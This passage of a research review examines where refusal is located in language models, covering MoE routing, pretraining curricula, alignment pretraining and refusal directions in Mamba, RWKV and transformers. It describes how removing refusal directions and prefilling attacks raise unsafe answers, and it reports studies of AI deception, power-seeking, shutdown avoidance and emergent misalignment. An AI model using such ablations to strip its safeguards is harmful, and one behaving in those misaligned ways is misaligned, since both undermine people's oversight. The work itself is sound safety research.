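Kim and colleagues therefore also intervened by penalizing drift while fine-tuning on ordinary data with some harmful examples mixed in. In OLMoE, where the ordinary data were dialogue summaries, the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 62% to 5% and hardly changed the quality of the summaries. It had similarly large effects in seven other MoE models, including GPT-OSS and Llama 4.

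This is strong evidence that preserving the routing of harmful requests goes together with preserving refusal, but it doesn't show that refusal is located in the router. The penalty can also affect the layers that feed each router, and it could keep a harmful request's routing unchanged by keeping its activations unchanged. It may therefore have protected the harmfulness representation in the residual stream, with stable routing as a side effect. A cleaner test would take a model that had lost its refusals, restore only the original routing, and check whether the refusals returned.

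### When do experts specialise?

Fine-tuning can reuse an expert only if pretraining has already given that expert a suitable role. Several studies have used a measure called router saturation to examine how early routing settles. It compares the experts selected for a token partway through pretraining with those selected at the end.

*OLMoE* (2024) found that after 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the eight experts selected per token were the same as at the end. Chance would give 12.5%, since the model has 64 experts in each layer. After 40% of pretraining, the figure was up to about 80%. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports a similar pattern: agreement rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and was above 70% in most layers by the midpoint of training.

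How quickly routing settles depends partly on the architecture. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) compared two ways of turning router scores into weights. The common softmax makes the experts compete for a fixed total, whereas a sigmoid scores each expert separately before the scores are rescaled. Routing settled noticeably faster with the sigmoid. Later layers tended to settle before earlier ones, as they had in OLMoE.

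However, an expert could still change completely in how it processes tokens after the router has settled on which kinds to send it. *Ban&Pick* (2025) argues that routers usually settle before their experts have matured, and that experts keep specialising in whatever the router sends them for the rest of pretraining. Routing can also become less specialised later in training. In the small bilingual model studied in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the link between categories of input and particular experts formed early, then partly declined after the eighth pass through the data.

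So by the time safety fine-tuning begins, a pretrained model's router has a well-established routing pattern, and its experts have had a long time to adapt to it. The reuse hypothesis depends on both conditions. None of these saturation measurements specifically concerned harmful content, so they don't show that any expert had specialised in, say, text about weapons or fraud.

### Reuse of an expert or of a group?

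Another possibility is that fine-tuning reuses experts in groups. Lee, Kim and colleagues looked for sets of experts that the base model tends to select together. During training, they nudged Moonlight's router towards the base model's preferences without forcing its choices. Training on maths this way gave 45.8% accuracy on maths tests, compared with 29.4% for ordinary SFT. Shuffling the preferences among experts in the same group lowered the overall score by only about one point, so the router did not need to be nudged towards particular experts within a group.

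They then made training follow the shuffled preferences strictly. Swapping experts between groups lowered the maths-trained model's score by 15.2 points more than swapping them within a group, and the code-trained model's by 6.9 points more. The researchers conclude that post-training reuses specialisation at the level of groups of experts that work together. But strict enforcement had already damaged these models badly, so it is uncertain whether the result applies to normal training. The nudge also gave no clear advantage over ordinary SFT on Qwen3-30B, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite routed so evenly that it had few distinct groups to preserve.

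The evidence that fine-tuning reuses individual experts is therefore only indirect. Routing patterns form early and partly survive fine-tuning, requests on the same topic go to similar experts whatever their intent, and the outputs of single experts in finished models can carry much of the refusal signal. These findings are consistent with existing topic experts learning to refuse, but also with attention and earlier layers producing the harm signal and the experts only passing it on.

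To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same experts from a base model through safety training. OLMoE is a good candidate because its base and instruction-tuned versions are both public. Researchers could first find the experts whose outputs best control refusal in the tuned version. They could then check whether, in the base version, those experts already distinguished harmful from harmless requests better than other experts in the same layer. If so, fine-tuning would have built on experts that had already specialised during pretraining. If all the experts distinguished the requests about equally well, fine-tuning more likely reused the shared signal in the residual stream.

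## If pretraining is changed, does later fine-tuning land somewhere else?

Pretraining might not determine where refusal ends up, even if the OLMoE experts that best distinguished harmful requests before safety training turned out to carry refusal afterward. The middle layers of a network could be a good place both to represent harm and to influence the answer, whatever text the network was trained on. Refusal would then end up there without reusing the earlier representation of harm. Comparing finished models from different developers doesn't settle the question, because they differ in data, size, architecture and fine-tuning.

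A better test is to pretrain the same network in two ways, fine-tune both versions identically and compare where the trained behaviour is located in each. If the location differs more between the two versions than between repeated runs of the same version, the change in pretraining caused the difference. Pretraining is usually the most expensive stage of building a large model, so the most thorough experiment of this kind uses very small models.

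### Two copying tasks

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of five random symbols. In one task the right answer is the first symbol of the string, and in the other it is the last. The input doesn't name the task, so the network has to infer it from four solved examples, such as "kqzbn" with the answer "k", and then answer for a fifth string. If that string is "jaegm", the right answer is "j" when the example answers are first symbols and "m" when they are last symbols.

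The team compared two curricula, or schedules for mixing the training data. The balanced curriculum drew half of its sequences from each task throughout. The imbalanced curriculum began with 90% copy-last and 10% copy-first sequences and moved gradually to an even split. All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum reached at least 90% accuracy on new sequences for both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced curriculum did. The other 78 learned that the answer was either the first or the last symbol, then memorised the training sequences instead of learning to tell from the examples which one to copy.

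The researchers then looked for the components that each task used, leaving out the 78 networks that had failed to learn both. In one test they replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average. In another they used activation patching. They changed the answers in the four examples so that these followed the other task, which made the network switch tasks too, and then restored a single activation from the original run. They scored each activation by

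recovery = (accuracy after patching − accuracy on changed examples) / (original accuracy − accuracy on changed examples)

Accuracy was originally 99.6%, fell to 3.8% on the changed examples, and rose to 81.6% after patching. Patching therefore recovered 77.8 of the 95.8 percentage points lost, or 81%. The two activations that mattered most were the keys of the second attention layer, which help determine which tokens it takes information from, and the input to the second layer's MLP.

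| | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without second-layer attention | 2.06% | 99.1% | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Recovery from restoring the attention keys | 81% | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Recovery from restoring the MLP input | 55% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

Both tasks depend on the same attention layer in the balanced networks, but in the imbalanced networks copy-first depends mainly on attention and copy-last mainly on the MLP.

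The ablation results also suggest that the imbalanced networks copy the last symbol by default, and that second-layer attention overrides this when the examples call for the first. Without that attention, they score almost exactly what a network that always copied the last symbol would score, which is 100% on copy-last and about 2% on copy-first. The symbols come from a vocabulary of 50, so a random string begins and ends with the same symbol about 2% of the time. After the same ablation, the balanced networks score roughly what they would by guessing between the first and last symbols.

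The separation is only partial. Restoring both the keys and the values (the information passed on) of the second attention layer recovers copy-last completely, even in the imbalanced networks. The layer can therefore perform the task, although it normally doesn't need to. Recovery in these networks also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 percentage points for the figures in the table.

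### Refusal follows the earlier circuit

Next, Bruijns and colleagues trained the networks to refuse one of the two tasks by answering with a special refusal symbol. The other task was still permitted and made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Both groups learned to refuse the right task. The imbalanced networks rarely refused the permitted task at any point, but the balanced networks often refused it early in fine-tuning, and their accuracy on it fell before recovering.

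The kernel argument predicts this spillover, because the balanced networks processed the two tasks similarly. At the start of refusal training, the activations for the two tasks had a cosine similarity near 1 in the balanced networks and near 0 in the imbalanced ones. The similarity in the balanced networks then fell as they learned to refuse only one task.

The team again used patching to find the components behind refusal. They copied activations from a sequence of the refused task into a matching sequence of the permitted task and checked whether the network now refused. In the balanced networks, the attention keys triggered refusal and the MLP contributed nothing, while in the imbalanced networks the keys, values and MLP all contributed. In both groups, refusal depended on the components that had mattered most before refusal training, and the pretraining curriculum had determined which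 components these were. This is the most direct evidence for the reuse hypothesis so far, because the researchers deliberately changed the earlier circuit and causally tested its role before and after fine-tuning.

However, the patched activations carry information about which task the examples require. The test therefore traces how the network detects when to refuse, which is closer to locating a harmfulness representation than to finding the weights that fine-tuning changed. The network also had only two layers, and single-layer networks couldn't learn the tasks, so the second layer was bound to be involved. The informative result is that the MLP took part in refusal after one curriculum but not the other.

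The effect may be weaker in deeper networks. The team varied settings such as learning rate and network width, and compared how specialised each network's components were with its peak rate of wrongly refusing the permitted task. The correlation was −0.70 in two-layer networks but only −0.21 in four-layer ones, so specialisation accounts for about 49% of the variation in the first case and 4% in the second. However, a few balanced networks developed specialised components under unusual settings, and those networks also over-refused less. This suggests that the internal separation itself matters, not just some other effect of the curriculum.

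Starting with mostly copy-first sequences worked as well as starting with mostly copy-last ones, and so did a constant 85:15 mixture, although learning was slower. Mastering one task before the other seems to be what matters, and this happens by itself when one task is much more common. Ordinary pretraining text is full of such imbalances, so large models may already have more of this separation than the balanced networks suggest, but the experiment can't show how much.

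### Rules in a synthetic language

In the copying experiment, both tasks were equally legitimate until the researchers chose one to refuse. For a second experiment, Bruijns and colleagues built a small language whose sentences described people, with details such as a name, a job and a pet. It had five rules that a sentence could follow or break, one of which required anyone named Alice to be a builder. They trained four-layer transformers on a mixture of sentences that followed the rules, sentences that broke them and sentences to which no rule applied. For one group of models, 40% of the sentences broke rules throughout. For the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, but the total exposure to rule-breaking sentences was the same. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups in the same way on data without violations.

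After fine-tuning, both groups of networks broke almost no rules when they wrote freely. But when the researchers gave them a sentence that triggered a rule and asked for the relevant detail, such as Alice's job, the group with constant exposure put more probability on forbidden answers. The same pattern held with up to 40 rules.

Unlike in the copying experiment, the order mattered here. Networks whose share of rule-breaking text fell from 80% to 5% behaved as badly after fine-tuning as networks that saw 80% throughout. Fine-tuning did much more to improve networks whose share rose, even though those networks had broken more rules just before fine-tuning. A base model's behavior was therefore a poor guide to how well fine-tuning would work on it.

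The location also changed. To apply the rule about Alice, the network has to pass her name to the point where it states a job. Cutting the attention link between the name and the job in the first layer increased rule-breaking in both groups, but more in the group that had started with mostly rule-following text. The same cut had less effect the later the layer, and none of the cuts made the sentences ungrammatical. Patching the first layer's attention output from a sentence about Alice into one about someone else also made "builder" more likely, and this effect was again larger in the group that had started with mostly rule-following text.

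This difference in first-layer attention had already appeared during pretraining. Bruijns and colleagues found that the first layer's attention weights settle earlier than those of later layers, which may be why early text had such a lasting influence on that layer. As a result, fine-tuning on identical data left rule-following concentrated in the first layer in one group and more spread out in the other. But the networks had trained on the same 1,200 sentences hundreds of times, and a violation in this experiment is only a forbidden combination of facts, so the results leave open whether a model learns honesty in a similar way.

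### Toxic text and safety text at larger scale

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the pretraining data of a model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, so that it made up from 0% to 25% of the data. They expected the toxic text to make toxicity easier to remove later, because they had found in a toy network that features that were rare in training shared directions with other features more than common features did. If the toxicity direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with some unrelated feature, subtracting one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of that feature. Training on more toxic text should reduce this overlap.

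The model's internal representation of toxicity changed roughly as predicted. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for toxicity on each attention head. With 25% toxic text in the pretraining data, average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. In a model pretrained with 10% toxic text, steering the 30 selected heads at low strength reduced toxicity to 16.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 36.3 in the clean model.

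The effect on later training depended on the method. Before any intervention, the clean model scored 41.4 for toxicity and the model trained with 10% toxic text scored 49.5. After DPO, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5, so the model that started out more toxic ended up less toxic. After SFT, they were 39.3 and 37.6, a much smaller difference. The same preference training can therefore work far better on one base model than on another. But Li and colleagues didn't test whether DPO acted through the heads where toxicity had become easier to read, and in GPT-2 medium DPO worked through many small changes across the network. Having more heads with a clear toxicity signal may have made the behaviour easier to change, even if the change happened elsewhere in the network.

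In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of safety text for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety text included examples of refusals, along with harmful material rewritten to explain the danger. The researchers introduced it at the start of training, after 20%, after 60% or never, and trained the models only on safe text until then. In some versions, they also marked harmful passages with a special tag. All the models then went through the same instruction and safety training.

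With ordinary sampling, the safest models were those where this safety material was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. But a probe on the final layer separated safe from harmful text best when the material was there from the start, especially with the tags. A clearer representation of harmfulness didn't automatically make refusal more reliable. Introducing the material from the start did work best with a decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful-content tag, because that method uses the clearer signal directly.

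These results can't isolate the effect of timing, because models that started seeing safety text earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety text didn't consistently make the models safer. But that would also happen if there were an optimal amount, as there seemed to be for toxic text in Li and colleagues' experiment, where steering worked best at 10%. A cleaner comparison would give every model the same amount of safety text and vary only when it appears.

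### Text about how AI systems behave

The largest of these experiments measured something closer to values than refusal or toxicity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For others, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. For some models, these documents appeared only in the last 9% of training or only in a final 1%.

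The researchers then gave the models the same SFT and DPO and asked them to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios involving behaviors such as deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. The table shows the share of misaligned choices in scenarios that the synthetic documents also covered. For the post-training figures, the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

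| Pretraining text | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added in the last 9% | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI added in the final 1% | 74% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added in the last 9% | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned AI added in the final 1% | 1% | 9% |

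Stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect that lasted through post-training. The base model's misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Stories about misaligned AI, when added throughout, had no effect on the base model's answers to those questions.

The persistence is less surprising given what the post-training taught. According to Tice and colleagues, its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic content, while the scenarios concerned an AI pursuing its own ends. Fine-tuning may have left the earlier disposition in place because few examples addressed it. The reuse hypothesis instead holds that fine-tuning works through that disposition. Training directly against deception and power-seeking would show which explanation is right.

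The results for models trained on documents about misaligned AI are the most puzzling. When these documents appeared throughout pretraining, the base model was more misaligned than the ordinary one, but the finished model was less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, which is also how Li and colleagues explain their results on toxicity. When the documents appeared only at the end, the finished model was more misaligned than the ordinary one. Either the timing or the amount could explain this difference, since the models exposed throughout were trained on about ten times as many of the documents. The model exposed throughout also became much less misaligned early in the last 9% of training, while it was still being trained on these documents, and the researchers can't explain why. Each condition had only one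 training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

### How far later misalignment spreads

Pretraining could also affect how far misalignment spreads when a developer later fine-tunes a model on something bad. Tice and colleagues found that their stories about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) controlled pretraining more tightly in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* by using a synthetic language. Each prompt had a domain, which set its content, and a task, which set what part of the content to return. Every task had two possible answers, such as the last item or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily called one aligned and the other misaligned.

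One study pretrained small GPT-2 models on data in which 32.5% to 100% of the answers were misaligned. Each model was then trained to give aligned answers everywhere, and finally to give misaligned answers for one task in one domain. On the easiest task, misaligned answers in other domains rose by 15% to 18% whatever the pretraining mixture. On the hardest task, the rise was larger when more of the pretraining data was misaligned, going from about 7% to 15%.

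On the hardest task, more misaligned pretraining text mostly made the behaviour spread further beyond the domain used for fine-tuning. The effect in other domains grew from 7% to 15%, or from 20% to 37% of the effect in the fine-tuning domain. Dividing 7% by 0.20 and 15% by 0.37 gives the effect in the fine-tuning domain itself, which grew only from about 35% to 41%. Pretraining still had an influence after the intermediate alignment training, even though that training was the same for every model.

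Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment spread further on tasks the model had learned well. They suggest that the model performs a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in the others. This explanation fits the shared circuits in the copying experiment, but they didn't look inside the models to check it.

Activations recorded before fine-tuning give some indication of where misalignment will spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues used them to predict how well aligned a model's answers would be, and the predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The predictions succeeded with activations from the pretrained model, as one would expect if pretraining had partly determined the outcome. However, some questions may elicit harmful answers from any model. Repeating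 the prediction with activations from an unrelated model would help to test this. If those activations predicted the answers equally well, the original predictions would mostly reflect the questions and not the particular model's pretraining.

A second analysis in the same work is closer to the kernel argument. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how much of each evaluation question's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. At a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely the question's later shift in activation matched the shifts on the training prompts, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. At the last layer, overlap with the main directions explained only 26%. The researchers measured the overlap in instruction-tuned models and used only LoRA, so the result provides little evidence about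 pretraining in particular.

### The missing measurement

The copying networks are the only ones in which researchers changed pretraining and then traced refusal to particular components. In the larger models, they measured how pretraining affected behaviour or what a probe could detect, but did not locate the fine-tuned behaviour. Those models could behave differently just because the same components produce a stronger or weaker signal.

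Tice and colleagues' models would be well suited to testing this, since they are public and share an architecture. Researchers could train each base model to refuse with the same data, then patch individual layers and heads to see which ones produce the refusals. Repeating this fine-tuning several times for each model would show how much the location varies by chance. If refusal depended on different components after different pretraining, the result from the copying networks would extend to a realistic language model. If it depended on the same components every time, the location would more likely be explained by the architecture or the text that the models had in common. The experiments so far can't distinguish those two influences, because they compare networks of the same design and change only the training text or its timing.

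## Does the kind of architecture change where refusal is found?

To measure the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train different designs on the same text, give them the same safety training and compare where refusal ends up. Two detailed studies from September 2026 compare public models instead. One reports that refusal works in much the same way in models with and without attention, while the other finds clear differences among three transformers.

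### How a model can do without attention

Attention lets each token look back at every earlier token individually. A recurrent model instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token, so anything a later token learns about earlier ones has to pass through that state. A state-space model is a recurrent model with a particular kind of update. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a layer that receives the input xₜ computes

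hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ

where h is the state and y is the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. A and D stay the same for every token, while the layer computes B, C and the step size Δ afresh from each input. Suppose the state is a single number, currently 5, with A = −1, B = 1 and an input of 3. A step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds 0.3, giving 4.8. A step size of 2 keeps only 14% and adds 6, giving 6.7. The step size therefore controls both how much the layer forgets and how much it takes in.

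RWKV-6 is a recurrent model that updates its state differently. Its time-mix sublayers carry information along the whole text, while its channel-mix sublayers work much like an MLP but also take in the previous token's input. Hybrids combine recurrent layers with some attention. Zamba2-7B, for instance, has attention at 13 of its 81 layers and Mamba layers elsewhere. Hybrids are now common. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, recent Qwen and Kimi models use a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, while Granite and Nemotron use Mamba layers.

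All of these models have a residual stream, so researchers can look for directions in it as they do in transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced several transformer results, including steering with the difference between average activations. It also introduced a method for steering the recurrent state, which transformers don't have.

### Moving a refusal direction between models

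In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested whether models with different architectures represent refusal in the same way. They studied Falcon-Mamba most closely and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, RWKV-6, Zamba2 and a second Mamba model.

One can't simply copy a direction from one model to another, because the hundredth number in Llama's activations has nothing to do with the hundredth number in Falcon-Mamba's. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran the same prompts through both models and looked for the rotation R that brought the activations closest together:

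minimise ‖R·X₁ − X₂‖, subject to RᵀR = I

Each column of X₁ holds the first model's activations on one prompt, and the same column of X₂ holds the second model's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't magnify a distinction that is weak in the first model. However, removing the rotated direction had little effect unless each coordinate was rescaled before fitting the rotation.

They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on Llama and rotated into Falcon-Mamba scored 1.00, even on prompts matched for wording. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, in which the two models' activations came from different prompts, the score fell to 0.33.

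They then rotated Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2 and removed it while each model answered harmful requests. The table shows how often the answers were unsafe.

| Model and place of removal | No intervention | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
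| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The result is weaker for RWKV-6 because removing a random direction also made about a third of the answers unsafe. The automatic judge may have overcounted those unsafe answers. Two human raters checked a small sample and found 17 of 28 answers unsafe with Llama's direction removed, but only 1 of 17 with a random direction removed.

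Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that refusal is one representation shared across architectures. Their rotation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a rotation can turn any single direction into any other. They fitted it on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so the best rotation would tend to align the harmful–harmless difference in any two models that had one. In Falcon-Mamba, the rotated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the model's own refusal direction. Removing it was therefore almost the same intervention as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction, which made 41.5% of answers unsafe.

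The mismatched pairs don't settle the question either. The shuffling probably paired many harmful prompts with harmless ones. Otherwise the average difference between the two groups would have survived, and the probe should still have worked. A stricter control would shuffle prompts only within each group. If the probe still transferred, the models might have little in common except that each separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

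A test with few labelled examples gives better evidence of a richer similarity between the models. Bosco and Srinivasan used 64 labelled prompts and tested on a category of harm that none of them covered. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a direction computed from Falcon-Mamba's activations on the 64 prompts detected 62.8% of the harmful test prompts. A direction from Llama, carried over by a more flexible linear map fitted on the same 64 prompts, detected 74.2%. Llama's direction, which came from many more labelled prompts, must have contained information about harm in general that was also useful in Falcon-Mamba.

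A single direction can control refusal in models without attention. The harm signal also seems to appear before safety training in these models, as it does in transformers. In five base Mamba models, with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, probes on the step size scored 0.89 to 0.99. A model can evidently represent harmfulness and still hardly ever refuse. In Codestral-Mamba, a coding model that rarely refuses, a probe detected harm perfectly, but amplifying the direction had no effect at low strength and produced gibberish, not refusals, at high strength.

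### Reading the signal where a layer writes it

Within a Falcon-Mamba layer, harm is much easier to detect from some parts than from others. On prompts matched for wording, probes scored 0.78 on C, 0.79 on B, 0.95 on the step size and 0.99 on the layer's output, while a probe limited to surface features scored 0.54. The step size did not matter for refusal, however. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced it with a constant, harm could still be detected perfectly from the output, and the model refused 23 of 24 harmful requests, compared with 22 before.

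Their main claim about location concerns a layer's output before it is added to the residual stream. In a transformer, they took this output from the attention sublayer. They computed the refusal direction from either this output or the residual stream, then added it during an attack that dictates how the answer must begin. Without the added direction, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on both models in the table.

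| Direction computed from | Direction added to | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The 100% figure mostly reflects broken text, which the judge counted as unsafe. The first two results for Falcon-Mamba are identical because its layers add only this one output to the stream, so adding a vector just before or just after that step gives the same sum. In Mistral, an MLP comes between the two places, so they could have given different results. The difference was within sampling error, so where the researchers computed the direction mattered more than where they added it.

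A likely reason is that the residual stream contains everything earlier layers have written. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts already differ by (0, 4) in the stream because of their topics, and the current layer adds a difference of (1, 0) that drives refusal. The direction computed from the layer's output alone is (1, 0), while the direction computed from the stream after that layer is (1, 4). Increasing refusal by one unit along the second direction also shifts the topic by four units, which could easily ruin the text.

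### Why did the residual stream work before?

This finding conflicts with a lot of earlier work. Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal in 13 chat models using directions they computed in the residual stream. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) also steers refusal in the residual stream, but builds its directions from learned features instead of differences between averages.

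Differences in how the directions were chosen may explain much of the conflict. Arditi and colleagues tested candidates from many layers and from the few tokens just before the answer, then discarded any that disturbed the model's responses to harmless prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan averaged activations over the prompt's tokens, which probably brings in more of the prompt's topic, and pushed at several layers at once. Applying Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure to both the fresh output and the residual stream would be a fairer comparison.

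The strength of the push also matters. When Bosco and Srinivasan pushed much more gently, the residual direction worked within a narrow range of strengths. In Llama, a push of 5% of the activation's size reduced attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% without breaking the text. The direction from the attention output, added at the same place and strength, reduced it only to 20%. These figures come from just 40 prompts, but they suggest that a residual direction does carry the refusal signal and is just harder to use.

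In RWKV-6, pushing the residual stream by four times its own size, in either the refusal direction or a random one, left attack success at exactly 47.5%. A far smaller push at the time-mix output lowered attack success to 17.5% in the refusal direction and raised it to 82.5% in a random one. The time-mix output feeds into the same stream, so it is hard to see how the larger push could have no effect. It may not have reached the later layers, which should be checked first.

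These steering results also all come from short answers of 64 tokens. For 256-token answers, none of the steering strengths that Bosco and Srinivasan tried on Falcon-Mamba both stopped the attacks and kept the text coherent.

### Three transformers and three kinds of safety training

Nguyen and colleagues examined how much the training method and the model each affect where refusal is located. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with plain SFT, SFT on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no copy of the original model for comparison. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they used a different set of 11,179 safety prompts for it, and its results could reflect the data as well as the method.

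They used activation patching to find the component with the largest effect on refusal in each of the nine models.

| Model | Plain SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention head, layer 30 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MLP, layer 40 | MLP, layer 39 | MLP, layer 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP, layer 32 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 32 |

The change from an attention head to an MLP appears only in Llama, where the head suppressed refusal with an effect of −0.33 after plain SFT, −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects whatever the training method. In Gemma, many components had similar effects after plain SFT and ORPO, so a different sample of prompts could easily change which one ranks first. The comparison also favours MLPs, because an MLP is a whole sublayer, while a head is only one of 16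 or 32 in its layer.

All nine components are close to the end of the network, but the method makes that likely. Nguyen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at each layer, then searched for components in the five layers where patching had the largest effects. By the last few layers, the stream already contains most of the answer, so patching it will change the output a lot in almost any model. Arditi and colleagues had excluded the last fifth of the layers for a related reason.

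The refusal directions did differ by training method. In all three models, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. In Qwen, the direction was strongest in layers 22 to 30 after plain SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually stronger through the network after training with reasoning. Timing may partly explain this. The reasoning-trained versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so whether they will refuse may not be settled by the end of the prompt.

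The side effects of steering depended more on the model. When Llama had been trained with plain SFT, steering it towards refusal at a strength of 10 cut its accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 35.5% to zero. Gemma's accuracy stayed at about 53% even at a strength of 20. Nguyen and colleagues infer that refusal and general ability overlap in Llama and are separate in Gemma. But the same steering strength may be larger relative to the size of the activations in Llama than in Gemma, which would produce a similar contrast.

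They also report a trade-off, since no method spread refusal over many components, preserved general ability and allowed correction through small edits at the same time. Training Gemma with ORPO spread refusal widely and stopped nearly all attacks, but the model refused 31.6% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Steering a single attention head away from refusal didn't reduce that rate, but steering whole layers reduced it to 20.4%.

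Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions, because changing one component will usually do little if refusal is spread evenly over many. The evidence on small edits is also limited. In Llama, the code for steering a head disrupted the model even at a strength of zero, making it repeat the question, so that failure is not evidence about how correctable Llama is. The trade-off was found in nine models, each trained once, and another method might avoid it.

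### Separating architecture from training data

The three models that Nguyen and colleagues describe as architecturally distinct are all transformers of similar size. They differ in the number of layers and attention heads, but also in pretraining data and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). Gemma-2-9B was also trained partly by distillation, learning to imitate the predictions of a larger model. Any of these differences could explain why refusal looks different in Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues suggest distillation as an explanation but did not test it.

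Qwen also started out safer. Before the team's safety training, it gave unsafe answers to 33% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 66% for Llama and 72% for Gemma. The paper describes all three as base models, but it also calls Qwen3-8B a reasoning model whose thinking mode the team had to switch on or off. Base models don't normally have such a mode, so Qwen may already have been through instruction and safety training.

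The same confounding affects Bosco and Srinivasan's results, though less severely where they found similarities. If refusal works similarly in models that differ in both architecture and data, neither difference prevents that similarity. It may still come from what the models have in common, such as web text about crime or transcripts of chatbots refusing. Where the models differ, as with the weaker result for RWKV-6, architecture is one of several possible causes.

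A much better matched pair of models already exists. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet layers in place of the transformer's attention layers that cover only a limited span of preceding text. Ai2, the research institute that built both, describes them as closely matched in data, tokenizer and training recipe, but *OLMo Hybrid 7B* lists a different learning-rate schedule and data mix. Ai2 also reports that the hybrid reached the transformer's score on a general-knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens, so differences in ability could affect the comparison too.

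Researchers could fine-tune both base models on the same refusals, several times each, and use patching to find the sublayers that produce refusal. The two networks have different parts, but researchers could still compare the relative depth of these sublayers and whether they move information between tokens or process one token at a time. If the location of refusal varied more between the two designs than between repeated runs of the same design, architecture would be the leading explanation. To rule out the remaining differences, researchers could pretrain smaller versions of both designs on identical text in the same order. They could also train each design on two different curricula, as Bruijns and colleagues did with their copying networks, to see whether the architecture or the text has more influence.

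A hybrid model also allows a comparison within a single network, where every layer has learned from the same text. In Zamba2, removing the refusal direction had a far larger effect at the Mamba layers than at the attention layers, which is a first hint that layer type matters. But Bosco and Srinivasan intervened on Mamba layers 20 to 32 and on attention at layers 36 to 60, and used different strengths, so the difference could also come from depth or strength. Comparing neighbouring layers of each type, with interventions scaled to the size of each layer's output, would remove most of this ambiguity.

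## When further fine-tuning weakens safety, what is lost and what remains?

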